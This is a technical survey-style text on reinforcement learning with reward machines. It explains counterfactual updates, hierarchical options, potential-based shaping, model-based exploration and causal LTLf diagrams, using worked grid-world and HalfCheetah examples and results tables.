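The product MDP gives the corridor agent the memory it lacked, but it does not make the reward easier to find. To address this, Toro Icarte and colleagues start from the fact that someone had to program the reward function. A standard agent receives a number after every step but cannot read the code that produces it. An agent that could read the code would know which events lead to a reward before earning one.

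The main test environment is the office world, a 12-by-9 grid with walls and doors. The agent moves up, down, left or right. It picks up coffee or mail by entering certain cells and delivers what it carries by entering the office. Four cells are named A, B, C and D. Others contain decorations, which break if the agent steps on them.

### Reward machines

A reward machine, which reads labels and outputs rewards, has five parts:

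- a finite set U of states
- an initial state u₀
- a set F of terminal states, which end the episode
- a transition function δᵤ(u, ℓ), which gives the next state from state u on label ℓ
- a function δᵣ(u), which gives the reward function that applies while the machine is in state u

Because δᵣ returns a whole reward function, a machine can also charge a robot for the force it uses at each step. A *simple* reward machine outputs just a number, which depends on the machine state and the label. The simple kind is enough for "deliver coffee to the office without breaking a decoration":

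| Machine state | Label contains | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no coffee | coffee | has coffee | 0 |
| no coffee | decoration | failed (terminal) | 0 |
| has coffee | office | delivered (terminal) | 1 |
| has coffee | decoration | failed (terminal) | 0 |

Any other label leaves the machine where it is and earns 0.

A reward machine with one state can express any Markovian reward. A machine with two states can give a bonus for every second delivery, which no LTLf formula can express. But no reward machine can count without limit, because it has finitely many states.

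Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, in *LTL and Beyond*, show how to build a reward machine from a list of formulas φ₁, …, φₙ with rewards r₁, …, rₙ. They first translate each formula into a DFA. A state q of the machine then consists of one state from each DFA, and the machine's output on label ℓ is

ρ(q, ℓ) = Σ rₖ · [δₖ(qₖ, ℓ) is accepting]

The bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The machine gives a reward of rₖ whenever the latest label puts the k-th DFA in an accepting state. Camacho and colleagues prove that the machine gives the same reward as the formulas on every history. If the DFAs have m₁, …, mₙ states, the machine has at most m₁ × … × mₙ states.

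With d for a broken decoration, their formula for the coffee task is

G ¬d ∧ F(c ∧ F o) ∧ G(c → G(o ↔ last))

The final part requires that, once the agent has coffee, it is in the office at the last step and at no earlier one. This makes the formula true only on the first arrival with coffee, so the machine gives the reward only once, even if the episode continues.

The same construction works for every language that translates into DFAs, including LDLf, formulas about the past and regular expressions. Researchers therefore need to develop learning methods only once, for reward machines. A machine built from formulas is always a simple reward machine, so penalizing force still requires a handwritten machine or an extra reward from the environment.

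### One step, many updates

The baseline in this field is ordinary Q-learning on pairs of an environment state and a machine state. It makes one update per step. *Counterfactual experiences for reward machines*, or CRM, makes one update for every machine state. After a step from s to s′ under action a, the agent goes through all the states ū in U and asks what the machine would have done from there:

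ū′ = δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′)) and r̄ = δᵣ(ū)(s, a, s′)

It then updates Q(s, ū, a) as if it had really been in ū, received r̄ and moved to ū′.

Suppose the corridor agent has no coffee and steps right from cell 3 into the office. All entries are zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The step produces two updates:

| Machine state | Outcome of the step | Entry for stepping right in cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| no coffee (real) | reward 0, still no coffee | stays at 0 |
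| has coffee (counterfactual) | reward 1, errand finished | rises from 0 to 0.5 |

The agent has never had coffee, but its table now contains the right action for being in cell 3 with coffee. If it later steps right from cell 2 to cell 3, still without coffee, the entry for taking that step with coffee rises to 0.225. A plain learner would learn from these steps only that going to the office is a poor way to get coffee. With CRM, the table may already contain the route to the office when the agent first finds coffee. If the agent chooses each action by coin flip, the first positive entry appears after 14 steps on average with CRM and 34 without it, because with CRM any arrival at the office is enough, even without coffee.

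The effect is much larger in the earlier six-event task, where a wrong event ends the episode and a plain learner needs 5,460 episodes on average. With CRM, the first time the agent triggers the final event, even at the wrong moment, it learns that this event would complete the sequence. The next time it triggers the fifth event, it learns that this event is the right one at the fifth stage, and so on back to the first. On average, each stage takes at most four random tries, so the agent learns the whole sequence within 24 episodes. This is close to the best case for CRM, because every event is available at every moment.

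Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning with CRM converges to an optimal policy. Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof still applies because the counterfactual examples have the right probabilities. Having coffee doesn't affect where a step right from cell 3 leads, so a real step taken without coffee is also a fair sample of a step taken with it.

This argument fails when progress in the task changes the environment. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot that collects boxes and leaves each box's cell empty. If CRM used a later visit to box 1's cell to update the machine state in which box 1 has not been collected, the agent would learn that going there collects nothing. They therefore restrict CRM to machine states that the agent can still reach. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement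 Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) considers environments whose transitions change from one phase to the next. A step is then a valid sample only for machine states in the same phase. If the agent misjudges the phase, a single step wrongly updates every machine state the agent assigns to that phase.

CRM also multiplies the effect of a wrong label, because the agent uses each label to update every machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that labels are always correct, an assumption that Parac and colleagues drop.

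The original version of this method, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state. QRM and CRM perform identical updates when Q-values are stored in tables. With neural networks, QRM trains one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input. *About Time* (2025) extends the idea to machines with clocks, where the agent also computes what a step would have earned at other clock readings. This gave significantly higher returns on a taxi task and a frozen-lake task with time limits.

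### Options, and why they can choose a worse route

*Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines*, or HRM, divides the task along the transitions of the machine. It uses options, which are policies with rules for where they can start and when they stop. HRM learns one option for each pair of connected machine states. In the corridor, one option takes the agent from "no coffee" to "has coffee" and another from "has coffee" to "finished". An option receives a bonus for causing its own transition and can receive a penalty for causing a different one. A high-level policy learns from the machine's actual rewards which option to follow next.

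When the task is to deliver both coffee and mail, the high-level policy can choose to fetch the closer one first. The options also get feedback far more often than a plain learner does. The coffee option receives its bonus the first time the agent reaches the coffee, however far away the office is. As with CRM, all options learn from every step.

The drawback is that each option learns to finish as quickly as possible, regardless of what the agent must do next. Suppose the corridor has eight cells, numbered 0 to 7, with the office in cell 7 and coffee machines in cells 0 and 5. The agent starts in cell 2. The coffee in cell 0 is two steps away and the coffee in cell 5 is three, so the coffee option learns to go left. The whole errand then takes 9 steps and gives a discounted return of 0.43 with γ = 0.9. Going right takes 5 steps and gives 0.66.

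The high-level policy cannot correct this because both coffee machines lead to the same state, "has coffee", so there is only one option for fetching coffee. Giving each coffee machine its own state in the reward machine would let the policy choose between them, but it would make the reward machine larger. The same thing happens in the office world, where HRM goes to the nearest coffee even when using another would make the whole route shorter.

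*Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (2026) shows that methods of this kind converge when the goal is to maximise average reward. Q-learning over options learns the best policy that can be built from those options, and the choice of options determines whether that policy is also the best overall.

### Shaping rewards from the machine

Another way to give feedback earlier is to add extra rewards, but badly chosen ones, such as a bonus for every visit to the coffee, can change the task. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), the potential, and replaces the reward by

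r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the short reason. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra terms cancel except for two, so the new return is

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence the potential of the starting state. If all terminal states have potential 0, every policy's return from a given start changes by the same constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

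*Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL* (Camacho, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applies shaping to LTLf automata to help planners, programs that have a model of the environment but search only a few steps ahead. In one example, a robot earns 100 if its patient takes medication without having taken any before lunch. The automaton's state after lunch is closer to acceptance than its initial state, and shaping turns that difference into a signal the planner can use.

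*LTL and Beyond* adapts the idea to learning agents. It treats the reward machine as a tiny MDP in which the agent could choose the next label freely, and computes the best return v(u) from each machine state u. In the coffee task with γ = 0.9, "has coffee" has the value 1, because the label "office" would earn the reward at once. "No coffee" is one label further away and has the value 0.9. Terminal states have the value 0. The potential is the negative of this value, Φ = −v, which gives the following extra rewards:

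| Step | Original reward | Extra reward with Φ = −v | Extra reward with Φ = v |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary step without coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 | −0.09 |
| picking up coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| ordinary step with coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 | −0.1 |
| delivering the coffee | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | −1 |
| breaking a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | −0.9 |
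| breaking a decoration with coffee | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | −1 |

The last column shows why the sign matters. With Φ = v, no step would earn a positive total. Even the delivery would earn 1 − 1 = 0, and an ordinary step would earn less with coffee than without it. With the sign reversed, steps with coffee earn slightly more than steps without it, and the delivery earns 2.

The incentive is weaker than it looks, because the step that picks up the coffee earns nothing, while an aimless step without coffee earns 0.09. Wandering forever without coffee is worth 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9. Picking up coffee at once and then wandering forever is worth 0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9), which is also 0.9. These values must be equal because both behaviors earn nothing under the original reward, and shaping adds 0.9 to the value of every episode that starts without coffee. For the same reason, the value of the six-step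 errand in the corridor rises from 0.59 to 1.49.

The bonus for breaking a decoration has the same source. Breaking one moves the machine from a potential of −0.9 or −1 to a terminal state with potential 0, and the agent receives the difference. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that the guarantee requires good and bad terminal states to have equal potentials. A lower potential for "failed" would act as a real penalty, which could make a long detour around a decoration better than a short, risky route if the agent's moves were unreliable. Even without this penalty, the optimal policy avoids decorations because breaking one gives up the chance to deliver the coffee.

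Adding the same constant c to every reward can change the optimal policy when episodes end. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this corresponds to shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state, which breaks the rule about terminal states. If every step in the corridor earned an extra 0.2, endless wandering would be worth 2 and the six-step errand 1.53.

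Since proper shaping does not change the optimal policies, it can only affect what the agent tries while learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) shows that shaping has the same effect as adding Φ to the initial Q-values and learning from the original reward. In their grid experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues started every Q-value at 2, so shaping in the coffee task was equivalent to starting at 1.1 without coffee and at 1 with it. These values are no lower than any return the agent can achieve, so the agent still has reason to try new actions, but it needs fewer trials to bring the Q-values down.

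If the table started at zero, the same shaping would be equivalent to starting at −0.9 and −1 without shaping, both of which are below every possible return. Actions the agent had already tried would soon look better than untried ones. Until the agent had delivered a coffee, breaking a decoration would look best.

### Results on two grids

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these methods with the plain learner, which also observes the machine state, so hidden progress can't explain any of the differences between them. The differences show how much the plain learner is hindered by rarely reaching a reward and learning only a little from each step.

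In the office world, the agent had to learn four tasks without breaking decorations: deliver coffee, deliver mail, visit A, B, C and D in order, and deliver both coffee and mail. It switched to another task after each episode. Every method had 60 runs, with ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. CRM quickly learned to perform all four tasks optimally and did far better than plain Q-learning. HRM improved faster than CRM at first but settled on worse policies. Shaping helped both CRM and plain Q-learning, but it made HRM worse for reasons the researchers could not establish.

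In a repeat of the test with only the hardest task, delivering both coffee and mail, CRM still did best, but its lead over plain Q-learning was smaller. With four tasks, each step also produces updates for the other three tasks' reward machines, so an agent looking for mail learns about coffee too.

HRM's worse policies may still have been good. The evaluation used average reward per step relative to an optimal policy, so a policy that takes 104 steps where 100 would do scores 0.96. Comparing discounted returns with γ = 0.9 would give the same policy only 0.66, so a chart of discounted returns can make a small detour look like a serious failure.

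The second grid resembles the game Minecraft. The agent collects wood, iron and grass and uses them at a workbench, a toolshed or a factory. In one of the ten tasks, making a bridge, it must collect iron and wood in either order and then use the factory. The longest task has five steps and ends with using an axe to get a gem. On ten random maps with six runs each, the methods ranked the same as in the office world, but the gap between plain Q-learning and the others was much larger. Toro Icarte and colleagues attribute the larger gap to rarer rewards and call plain Q-learning hopeless in this grid.

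*LTL and Beyond* reports similar results for QRM on four office tasks and ten Minecraft tasks, with 30 runs each. Adding shaping to QRM significantly sped up learning on both grids.

CRM and HRM save steps in the environment, but they need more computing for each one. These are average times for the same number of steps:

| Environment | Plain learner | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office world, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
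| Office world, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Minecraft grid, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |

On the Minecraft grid, the plain learner could have taken about 38 times as many steps in the time CRM needed. If steps in a simulator take almost no time, comparing the learners by number of steps overstates CRM's practical advantage. For a physical robot, the number of steps is the better measure, because each step takes time and causes wear.

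### Moving balls and a running robot

The water world is a box in which coloured balls move at constant speed and bounce off the walls. The agent is a white ball that can speed up in four directions, and its tasks are to touch balls of certain colours, sometimes in a strict order. Positions and speeds are real numbers, so the researchers replaced the table with a version of DQN. CRM again learned the best policies, and HRM again learned faster at first but ended with lower performance. QRM and CRM performed about equally well, although CRM needed a larger network.

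Shaping did not help in this setting. In the test with all ten tasks it made every method worse, and *LTL and Beyond* found no benefit from adding it to QRM. *RECREG* (2026), which adds a safety mechanism to learning agents, reports a similar problem. In one of its tests, automated shaping slightly destabilised learning and led to a worse final policy. In another, the agent fell back to the safest possible behaviour and earned no reward. The proof that shaping preserves optimal policies still applies, but it does not guarantee that a neural network will find one. The equivalence with initial Q-values also helps little, because a network's initial outputs change as soon as training starts.

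HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged robot that runs along a line. At each step the agent chooses how much force to apply at each of six joints. Toro Icarte and colleagues used DDPG, a relative of DQN for continuous actions, and gave the robot two tasks designed to favour different methods. They ran each method 20 times on each task.

In the first task, the robot runs back and forth between points A and B for 1,000 steps. It receives a reward of 1,000 for each completed lap and a small penalty for using force. By the end of training, CRM completed about 9 laps per episode and HRM about 6. CRM learned to brake before each turning point. HRM ran at full speed until it reached the point, because its options ended there, then had to stop and turn around. DDPG on the product, without either method, was still no better than random after 30 million steps and more than three days of computing, so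 the additional training time available to a plain learner did not help on this task.

In the other task, a chain, the robot must pass B, C, D and E and reach F, and it earns 1,000 only at F. HRM clearly did best, reaching F in under 90 steps. CRM reached it in about 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable. CRM's counterfactual experience adds rewards only if a step the agent takes would have been rewarded in another machine state. In the lap task, this happens whenever the robot reaches a turning point at the wrong time, but in the chain task it can't happen until the robot reaches F. HRM's options earn bonuses at B, C, D and E, and because all the points lie in the same direction, finishing each stage quickly also helps the whole run.

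### Many subtasks in any order

When the agent can complete the parts of a task in any order, the machine needs a state for each set of completed parts. Eight parts can be completed in 40,320 different orders and need 2⁸ = 256 states. CRM makes one update per machine state, so its computing time grows as fast as the number of states.

Levina and colleagues reduce this growth with an algorithm called QCoRM, which learns one policy for each subtask instead of one for each machine state. With eight boxes to collect, it learns how to reach each box and the drop-off station, regardless of which boxes are already gone. It also records how many steps the agent typically needs to finish the task from each machine state, and uses these numbers to choose the next subtask.

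Policies for single subtasks could be as short-sighted as HRM's options. QCoRM counters this by making the reward for completing a subtask depend on the length of the whole episode, so the agent earns less if it rushes through one subtask in a way that delays the rest. Levina and colleagues prove that, in the tabular case, the algorithm keeps Q-learning's guarantee of an optimal policy. When they removed the dependence on episode length, the agent settled on worse policies in the water world, and on HalfCheetah it ran to the leftmost point without slowing down.

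Levina and colleagues tested the methods on four environments, with ten runs of up to a million steps each and a fixed starting position. On a grid with two boxes, HRM learned fastest, but with eight boxes it did not converge. QCoRM and CRM found an optimal policy in both cases, though CRM was slower. CRM could handle eight boxes only because they had merged equivalent machine states. Without merging, machines for more than five boxes did not fit in memory. In an office world where the agent delivered coffee to as many as six offices, HRM converged to worse policies and QCoRM again did best.

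In HalfCheetah, when the robot had to reach three points in any order, CRM learned faster than QCoRM at first, because QCoRM waits until the end of an episode to learn from completed subtasks. With four points, only QCoRM succeeded.

### Learning a model of the environment

CRM reuses each step in every machine state, but it never stores where the step led. QR-Max, the model-based algorithm by Trapasso and colleagues, does store this, and it learns each movement once for all machine states. It counts the visits to each pair of cell and action, and treats the pair as known after 39 visits. For each pair of machine state and newly entered cell, one visit is enough because the machine is deterministic. Like R-max, QR-Max gives unknown pairs the highest value that any policy could achieve. Each time a pair becomes known, the agent recomputes its whole Q-table from the model, so credit for a newly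 discovered reward reaches all the known earlier steps at once instead of spreading slowly.

On a 15-by-15 grid with 4 actions and 8 machine states, QR-Max needs at most 225 × 4 × 39 + 225 × 8 = 36,900 recorded visits before its model is complete. Standard R-max, which treats each pair of cell and machine state as a separate situation, needs 225 × 8 × 4 × 39 = 280,800.

Trapasso and colleagues also prove a bound on learning time, which the theorems for Q-learning and CRM do not provide. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps on which the agent's policy is more than ε below optimal is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. But the proof requires far more visits than the 39 they use. For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, its formula for estimating rewards on the same grid requires more than 13 million visits to each pair of cell and action. The evidence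 for a threshold of 39 comes from experiments.

Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, prove a different kind of bound, for tasks where the agent maximises average reward. The bound is on regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning compared with an optimal policy. Their analysis also covers reward machines with random transitions.

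The experiments with QR-Max used extended versions of the office world in which moves sometimes go in the wrong direction. The table shows the average number of steps, over ten runs, that each algorithm needed to find a policy statistically indistinguishable from the optimal one. QR-Max is given the current machine state but has to learn the machine's transitions, which QR-MaxRM and QRM are given from the start.

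| Task | QR-MaxRM | QR-Max | R-max | QRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, then coffee, then office, on an open 10 × 10 grid | 4,150 | 14,483 | 49,759 | 162,040 |
| A, B, C, D, then mail and coffee, then office, on the original map | 3,125 | 24,222 | 272,080 | 225,140 |
| The same long task on a 15 × 15 map | 5,806 | 159,597 | 1,581,301 | 891,160 |
| Coffee to the office in a maze with two coffee machines | 5,630 | 20,150 | 82,000 | 9,910,340 |

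Comparing QR-Max with R-max isolates the benefit of learning each movement only once, which reduces the number of steps by a factor of 3 to 11.

In the maze, coffee from the nearer coffee machine earns a reward of 1, and coffee from the farther one earns 1,000. QRM found the nearer machine and kept returning to it for millions of steps. Counterfactual updates help the agent learn more from the steps it takes, but they do not send it to places it has never visited. QR-Max treats unknown places as valuable, so it explored them and found the 57-step route for delivering the coffee worth 1,000.

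In a separate set of runs on the original map, QR-MaxRM needed 10,964 steps to learn the simple coffee task but 4,107 for the much longer task with A, B, C and D. The algorithm also applies its ordinary updates to counterfactual experience. If counterfactual updates count towards the 39 visits, a pair needs fewer real visits when the machine has more states. That would explain why the longer task took fewer steps, but the agent would then be estimating the chance of a wrong move from far fewer than 39 real samples.

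For continuous states, Trapasso and colleagues group similar states into buckets and run the same algorithm on the buckets. On continuous versions of the office world and a frozen-lake task, this came close to optimal in about 50 episodes, while a DQN that also received the machine state needed more than 500. With buckets, the guarantee holds only if the states in each bucket are close together, which their random grouping method makes likely but not certain.

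## Coffee or soda: adding causal knowledge in LTLf

A reward machine describes a task but not the environment in which the agent performs it. In the office world, the reward machine gave the agents the order of the task, coffee before the office, but they had to find every dead end by walking into it. Corazza and colleagues supply some of the missing knowledge of the environment as LTLf formulas, while a reward machine still specifies the goal.

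### Two drinks on a small grid

The main example is a 5-by-5 grid with walls, coffee, soda, an office and a flower pot. The agent moves in four directions and has to bring either drink to the office. Delivering soda or good coffee earns 1, but the coffee machine malfunctions 10% of the time and makes bad coffee, which earns only 0.1. Coffee is therefore worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 on average, which makes soda look like the better choice.

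Soda is worthless on this map because it lies behind a one-way door, and the flower pot blocks the only other way to the office. An agent that steps onto the flower pot can never leave that cell.

An ordinary reward machine cannot express the unreliable coffee, because each state and label lead to exactly one next state. Dohmen, Topper and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a version that can. In a probabilistic reward machine, τ(u, ℓ, u′) is the probability of moving from state u to state u′ on label ℓ, and σ(u, ℓ, u′) is the reward for that move. The machine for this task has five states:

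| Machine state | Label contains | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | coffee and no soda | good coffee | 0.9 | 0 |
| nothing | coffee and no soda | bad coffee | 0.1 | 0 |
| nothing | soda | soda | 1 | 0 |
| good coffee | office | finished | 1 | 1 |
| bad coffee | office | finished | 1 | 0.1 |
| soda | office | finished | 1 | 1 |

Any other label keeps the machine in its current state and earns a reward of 0. The agent cannot exchange bad coffee for good, because the machine leaves the "bad coffee" state only at the office.

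The randomness here occurs when the agent picks up the drink, and the machine's state then determines the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, the reward itself is random. This suits the paper's example of a miner, whose ore varies in purity and sells at a fluctuating price.

### Describing the map

Let s stand for soda, f for the flower pot and o for the office. Corazza and colleagues describe the grid with two formulas:

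- G(s → ¬o W f)
- G(f → G ¬o)

The formula G(s → ¬o W f) means that whenever the agent gets soda, it stays out of the office unless it reaches the flower pot first. The "until" (W) is weak because the agent may never reach the flower pot. The formula G(f → G ¬o) means that once the agent reaches the flower pot, it never gets to the office.

G(s → ¬o W f) alone does not rule out soda, because the trace {s}, {f}, {o} satisfies it. An agent with only this formula would have to allow for a delivery after touching the flower pot. Together, the two formulas are equivalent to G((s ∨ f) → G ¬o), which means the agent never reaches the office after getting soda or touching the flower pot.

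The notation comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal-Logic-Based Causal Diagrams* (Paliwal, Roy and colleagues, 2023). A temporal-logic-based causal diagram is a directed graph with an LTLf formula at each node. An arrow from φ to ψ means G(φ → ψ), and the whole diagram means the conjunction of these formulas. The diagram for the grid has two arrows, one from s to ¬o W f and one from f to G ¬o.

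Corazza and colleagues say that a diagram *holds* for an MDP if every attainable label sequence satisfies the diagram's formula. A sequence is attainable if the agent can produce it with positive probability under some choice of actions.

Like any LTLf formula, the diagram translates into a DFA, called the causal automaton. For the grid, three states are enough. The automaton starts in "office open" and moves to "office closed" when the agent gets soda or touches the flower pot. If the label {office} arrives while the office is closed, it moves to "impossible". This state is a rejecting sink, a non-accepting state that the automaton can never leave. If the diagram holds, no episode reaches it.

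### Ending episodes that can earn nothing

The algorithm uses the causal automaton to find situations in which further exploration is pointless:

1. Combine the causal automaton with the reward machine, so that each state is a pair and both parts read the same labels. Keep the original rewards, but replace the reward for any move into "impossible" with a large negative number m. Call the result B₁.
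2. Build B₂ in the same way from a copy of the reward machine with the sign of every reward reversed. Moves into "impossible" again receive a large negative number.
3. Compute the value of every state in B₁ and in B₂.
4. Make every state of B₁ terminal if its value is 0 in both machines.
5. Train the agent on the resulting machine with QRM, the Q-learning method for reward machines.

Step 3 uses value iteration, which applies the following equation repeatedly until the values settle:

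v(u) = max Σ τ(u, ℓ, u′) · ( σ(u, ℓ, u′) + γ v(u′) )

The maximum is over labels ℓ and the sum is over next states u′. As in the shaping method of *LTL and Beyond*, any label can be chosen, so the value is optimistic and can depend on a sequence of labels that is impossible in the grid.

The number m prevents this optimism from extending to sequences that the diagram rules out. Without it, the label "office" would still earn 1 after soda in B₁, and the maximum would select it. Corazza and colleagues set

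m = −1 − max |r| − max v(u)

where r runs over the rewards of the original machine and u over its states. In the coffee-or-soda task both maxima are 1, so m is −3. Any negative number would work here, because the alternative of never entering the office earns 0. The agent itself never receives m if the diagram holds.

If the machine is in state u, the expected return of any policy from then on is at least −v(u) computed in B₂ and at most v(u) computed in B₁. When both values are 0, every policy earns 0 from there, so the agent's choices no longer affect its return.

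The upper bound alone would not justify ending the episode if rewards could be negative. Suppose touching the flower pot gave a reward of −1, and the floor behind the one-way door were so slippery that the agent always slid into the pot. After the agent got soda, the value in B₁ would still be 0, because value iteration could choose labels that avoid the flower pot. Ending the episode then would keep the agent from receiving the −1, and it might wrongly prefer soda if its other options also led to negative rewards. In B₂ the value would be positive, so the algorithm would let the episode continue.

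In the coffee-or-soda task no reward is negative, so the lower bound is 0 everywhere and B₂ adds nothing. A later paper on teams of agents, *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues, 2025), uses only the upper bound. It considers only tasks that give a reward of 1 on completion and 0 before.

### The soda branch, step by step

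With γ = 0.9, value iteration gives these values:

| Reward machine state | Without the diagram | In B₁, office open | In B₁, office closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0 |
| good coffee | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| bad coffee | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| soda | 1 | never occurs | 0 |

Without the diagram, the best plan appears to be going to the soda and then the office, which gives the start a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. With the diagram, only coffee can lead to a reward, and the value of the start is 0.9 × 0.91, or about 0.82.

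Suppose the exploring agent now goes through the one-way door and reaches the soda. The label {soda} moves the reward machine from "nothing" to "soda" and the causal automaton from "office open" to "office closed". This pair of states has the value 0 in both B₁ and B₂, so the episode ends with a reward of 0 and the agent returns to the start. A QRM agent without the diagram would keep exploring behind the door until the episode timed out.

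The table's right-hand column also covers an agent that touches the flower pot while carrying coffee or nothing. Its episode also ends, because the causal automaton has moved to "office closed".

The diagram shortens failed attempts but does not prevent them. An agent whose Q-table is still full of zeros has no reason to avoid the soda, since ending early is also worth 0. Corazza and colleagues suggest that future work could also use the values for reward shaping. The diagram would matter for shaping because soda has a higher value than the average coffee in the original machine.

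### Why the optimal policy survives

The proof treats the algorithm as three changes to the reward machine and shows that each one is harmless.

Adding the causal automaton's state to the machine does not change the rewards. Two situations that differ only in that state have the same optimal Q-values, so a policy for the larger machine gives a policy for the original.

Replacing some rewards with m affects only moves into "impossible". If the diagram holds, these moves have probability 0, so they contribute nothing to any policy's return.

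Making a state terminal sets its future return to 0. The algorithm does this only where the future return would be 0 under every policy anyway, so every policy keeps its value and the best policy does not change.

QRM converges to an optimal policy for the changed machine, and these three steps show that the policy is also optimal for the original task. The theorem does not bound how many steps the diagram saves.

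### Four tests and a redundant automaton

Corazza and colleagues compared their method with QRM without causal knowledge on four tasks. They averaged the reward per step over 20 runs.

| Task | Grid | Knowledge in the diagram | Length of training shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring coffee or soda to the office | 5 × 5 | no office after soda or the flower pot | 20,000 steps |
| Open doors A and B in any order | 3 × 3 | A is a trap, so B cannot come after it | 40,000 steps |
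| Open doors A, B, C and D in any order | 6 × 6 | D is a trap, so no other door can come after it | 80,000 steps |
| Take a key and leave by the matching exit | 17 × 9 | door b rules out exit 1, and key 2 rules out exit 2 | 40,000 steps |

In the four-door task, the reward machine accepts all 24 orders, but adding one formula for the trap leaves only the six in which D comes last. As soon as the agent opens D too early, the value of the combined state falls to 0 and the episode ends.

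The last task is set in a small office building. Judged by the reward machine alone, the best route is again an impossible one. Leaving by exit 2 with key 2 earns a reward of 1 for certain, while leaving by exit 1 with key 1 earns 1 with probability 0.9. But the agent reaches key 2 through a one-way door and cannot get from there to exit 2.

The method with causal knowledge converged in fewer steps on all four tasks. Corazza and colleagues show this with learning curves but do not give a speed-up factor. All four environments suit the method well because each contains a trap or dead end that the diagram describes. How much the method helps must also depend on the episode time limit, since an agent without the diagram can stay trapped until time runs out. A shorter limit might save some of the same steps without the diagram, but the experiments did not test this.

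The causal automaton makes the machine larger, which could slow learning. An experiment tested this by repeating the coffee-or-soda task with an extra automaton that contained no useful information and multiplied the number of machine states by five. The method learned as fast as before. QRM updates every machine state after each step, so duplicate states probably add computing time but require few extra steps in the environment.

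This test covers only useless causal knowledge, because the extra automaton had no rejecting sink and so could not rule anything out. It gives little evidence about the effect of false knowledge, although Corazza and colleagues present it as evidence of robustness to mistakes and imprecision in the user's causal information.

### The earlier method

Paliwal and colleagues had already used causal diagrams to end episodes early, with a simpler test that doesn't involve values. Their introductory example is a farmer with one seed who wants a tree. The farmer can plant the seed (p) and wait for a tree to grow (g), or sell it (s) and try to buy a tree (b). The diagram contains p → X g, because a planted seed becomes a tree at the next step, and s → G ¬X b, because the money from the seed is never enough to buy a tree.

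The algorithm runs the causal automaton alongside the task automaton and looks for two kinds of state pair. A pair is *causally accepting* if every continuation that satisfies the diagram also completes the task, and *causally rejecting* if none does. Planting the seed leads to a causally accepting pair and ends the episode with a reward of 1, while selling it leads to a causally rejecting pair and ends the episode with 0. A breadth-first search finds these pairs in advance, in worst-case time proportional to the number of possible labels times the sizes of the two automata.

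Paliwal and colleagues tested this on three tasks with 10 runs each, again against QRM:

- In the small office building with two keys, the agent reached its best reward about 1.5 times as fast with the diagram.
- In a 25-by-25 office, the agent needed both keys, and taking key 2 first put key 1 out of reach. The diagram made learning about 3 times as fast.
- At a road crossing, the agent had to press a button, wait for a light and cross. The agent with the diagram learned faster on average.

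In the crossing example, the light comes on with probability 0.01 at each step after the agent presses the button, so the average wait is 100 steps. The diagram guarantees that the light will come on and that the agent will then cross, so the 2023 method ends the episode with a reward of 1 when the agent presses the button. Its successor, by Corazza and colleagues, ends an episode only when the remaining value is 0, so its agent would have to wait for the light.

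Certain success is harder to handle correctly than certain failure, because delay reduces the value of a reward of 1 but not of a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, a crossing after such a wait is worth about 0.08 when the agent presses the button, but the algorithm records 1. This overestimate does no harm at the crossing, where the button is the only way to succeed, but in a task with a quicker alternative it could make the agent choose the slower option. Paliwal and colleagues point out that their predictions assume episodes without a time limit, so an episode that would have timed out can receive the wrong reward. According to the 2025 paper on teams, the 2023 method lacks rigorous theoretical guarantees.

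The two methods also place different requirements on a diagram. Paliwal and colleagues call a diagram *compatible* with an environment if the agent can always continue its trace in a way that satisfies the formula. This allows p → X g, even though a trace that stops right after the planting violates it. Under the stricter condition that every attainable sequence must satisfy the formula, no diagram can require a later event, because an episode might stop first. The small-office diagram of Corazza and colleagues breaks this rule with the formula c → X X X X k₂, which requires the agent to be at key 2 exactly four steps after passing door c. The route to the reward never passes door c, so the error does not affect the best policy.

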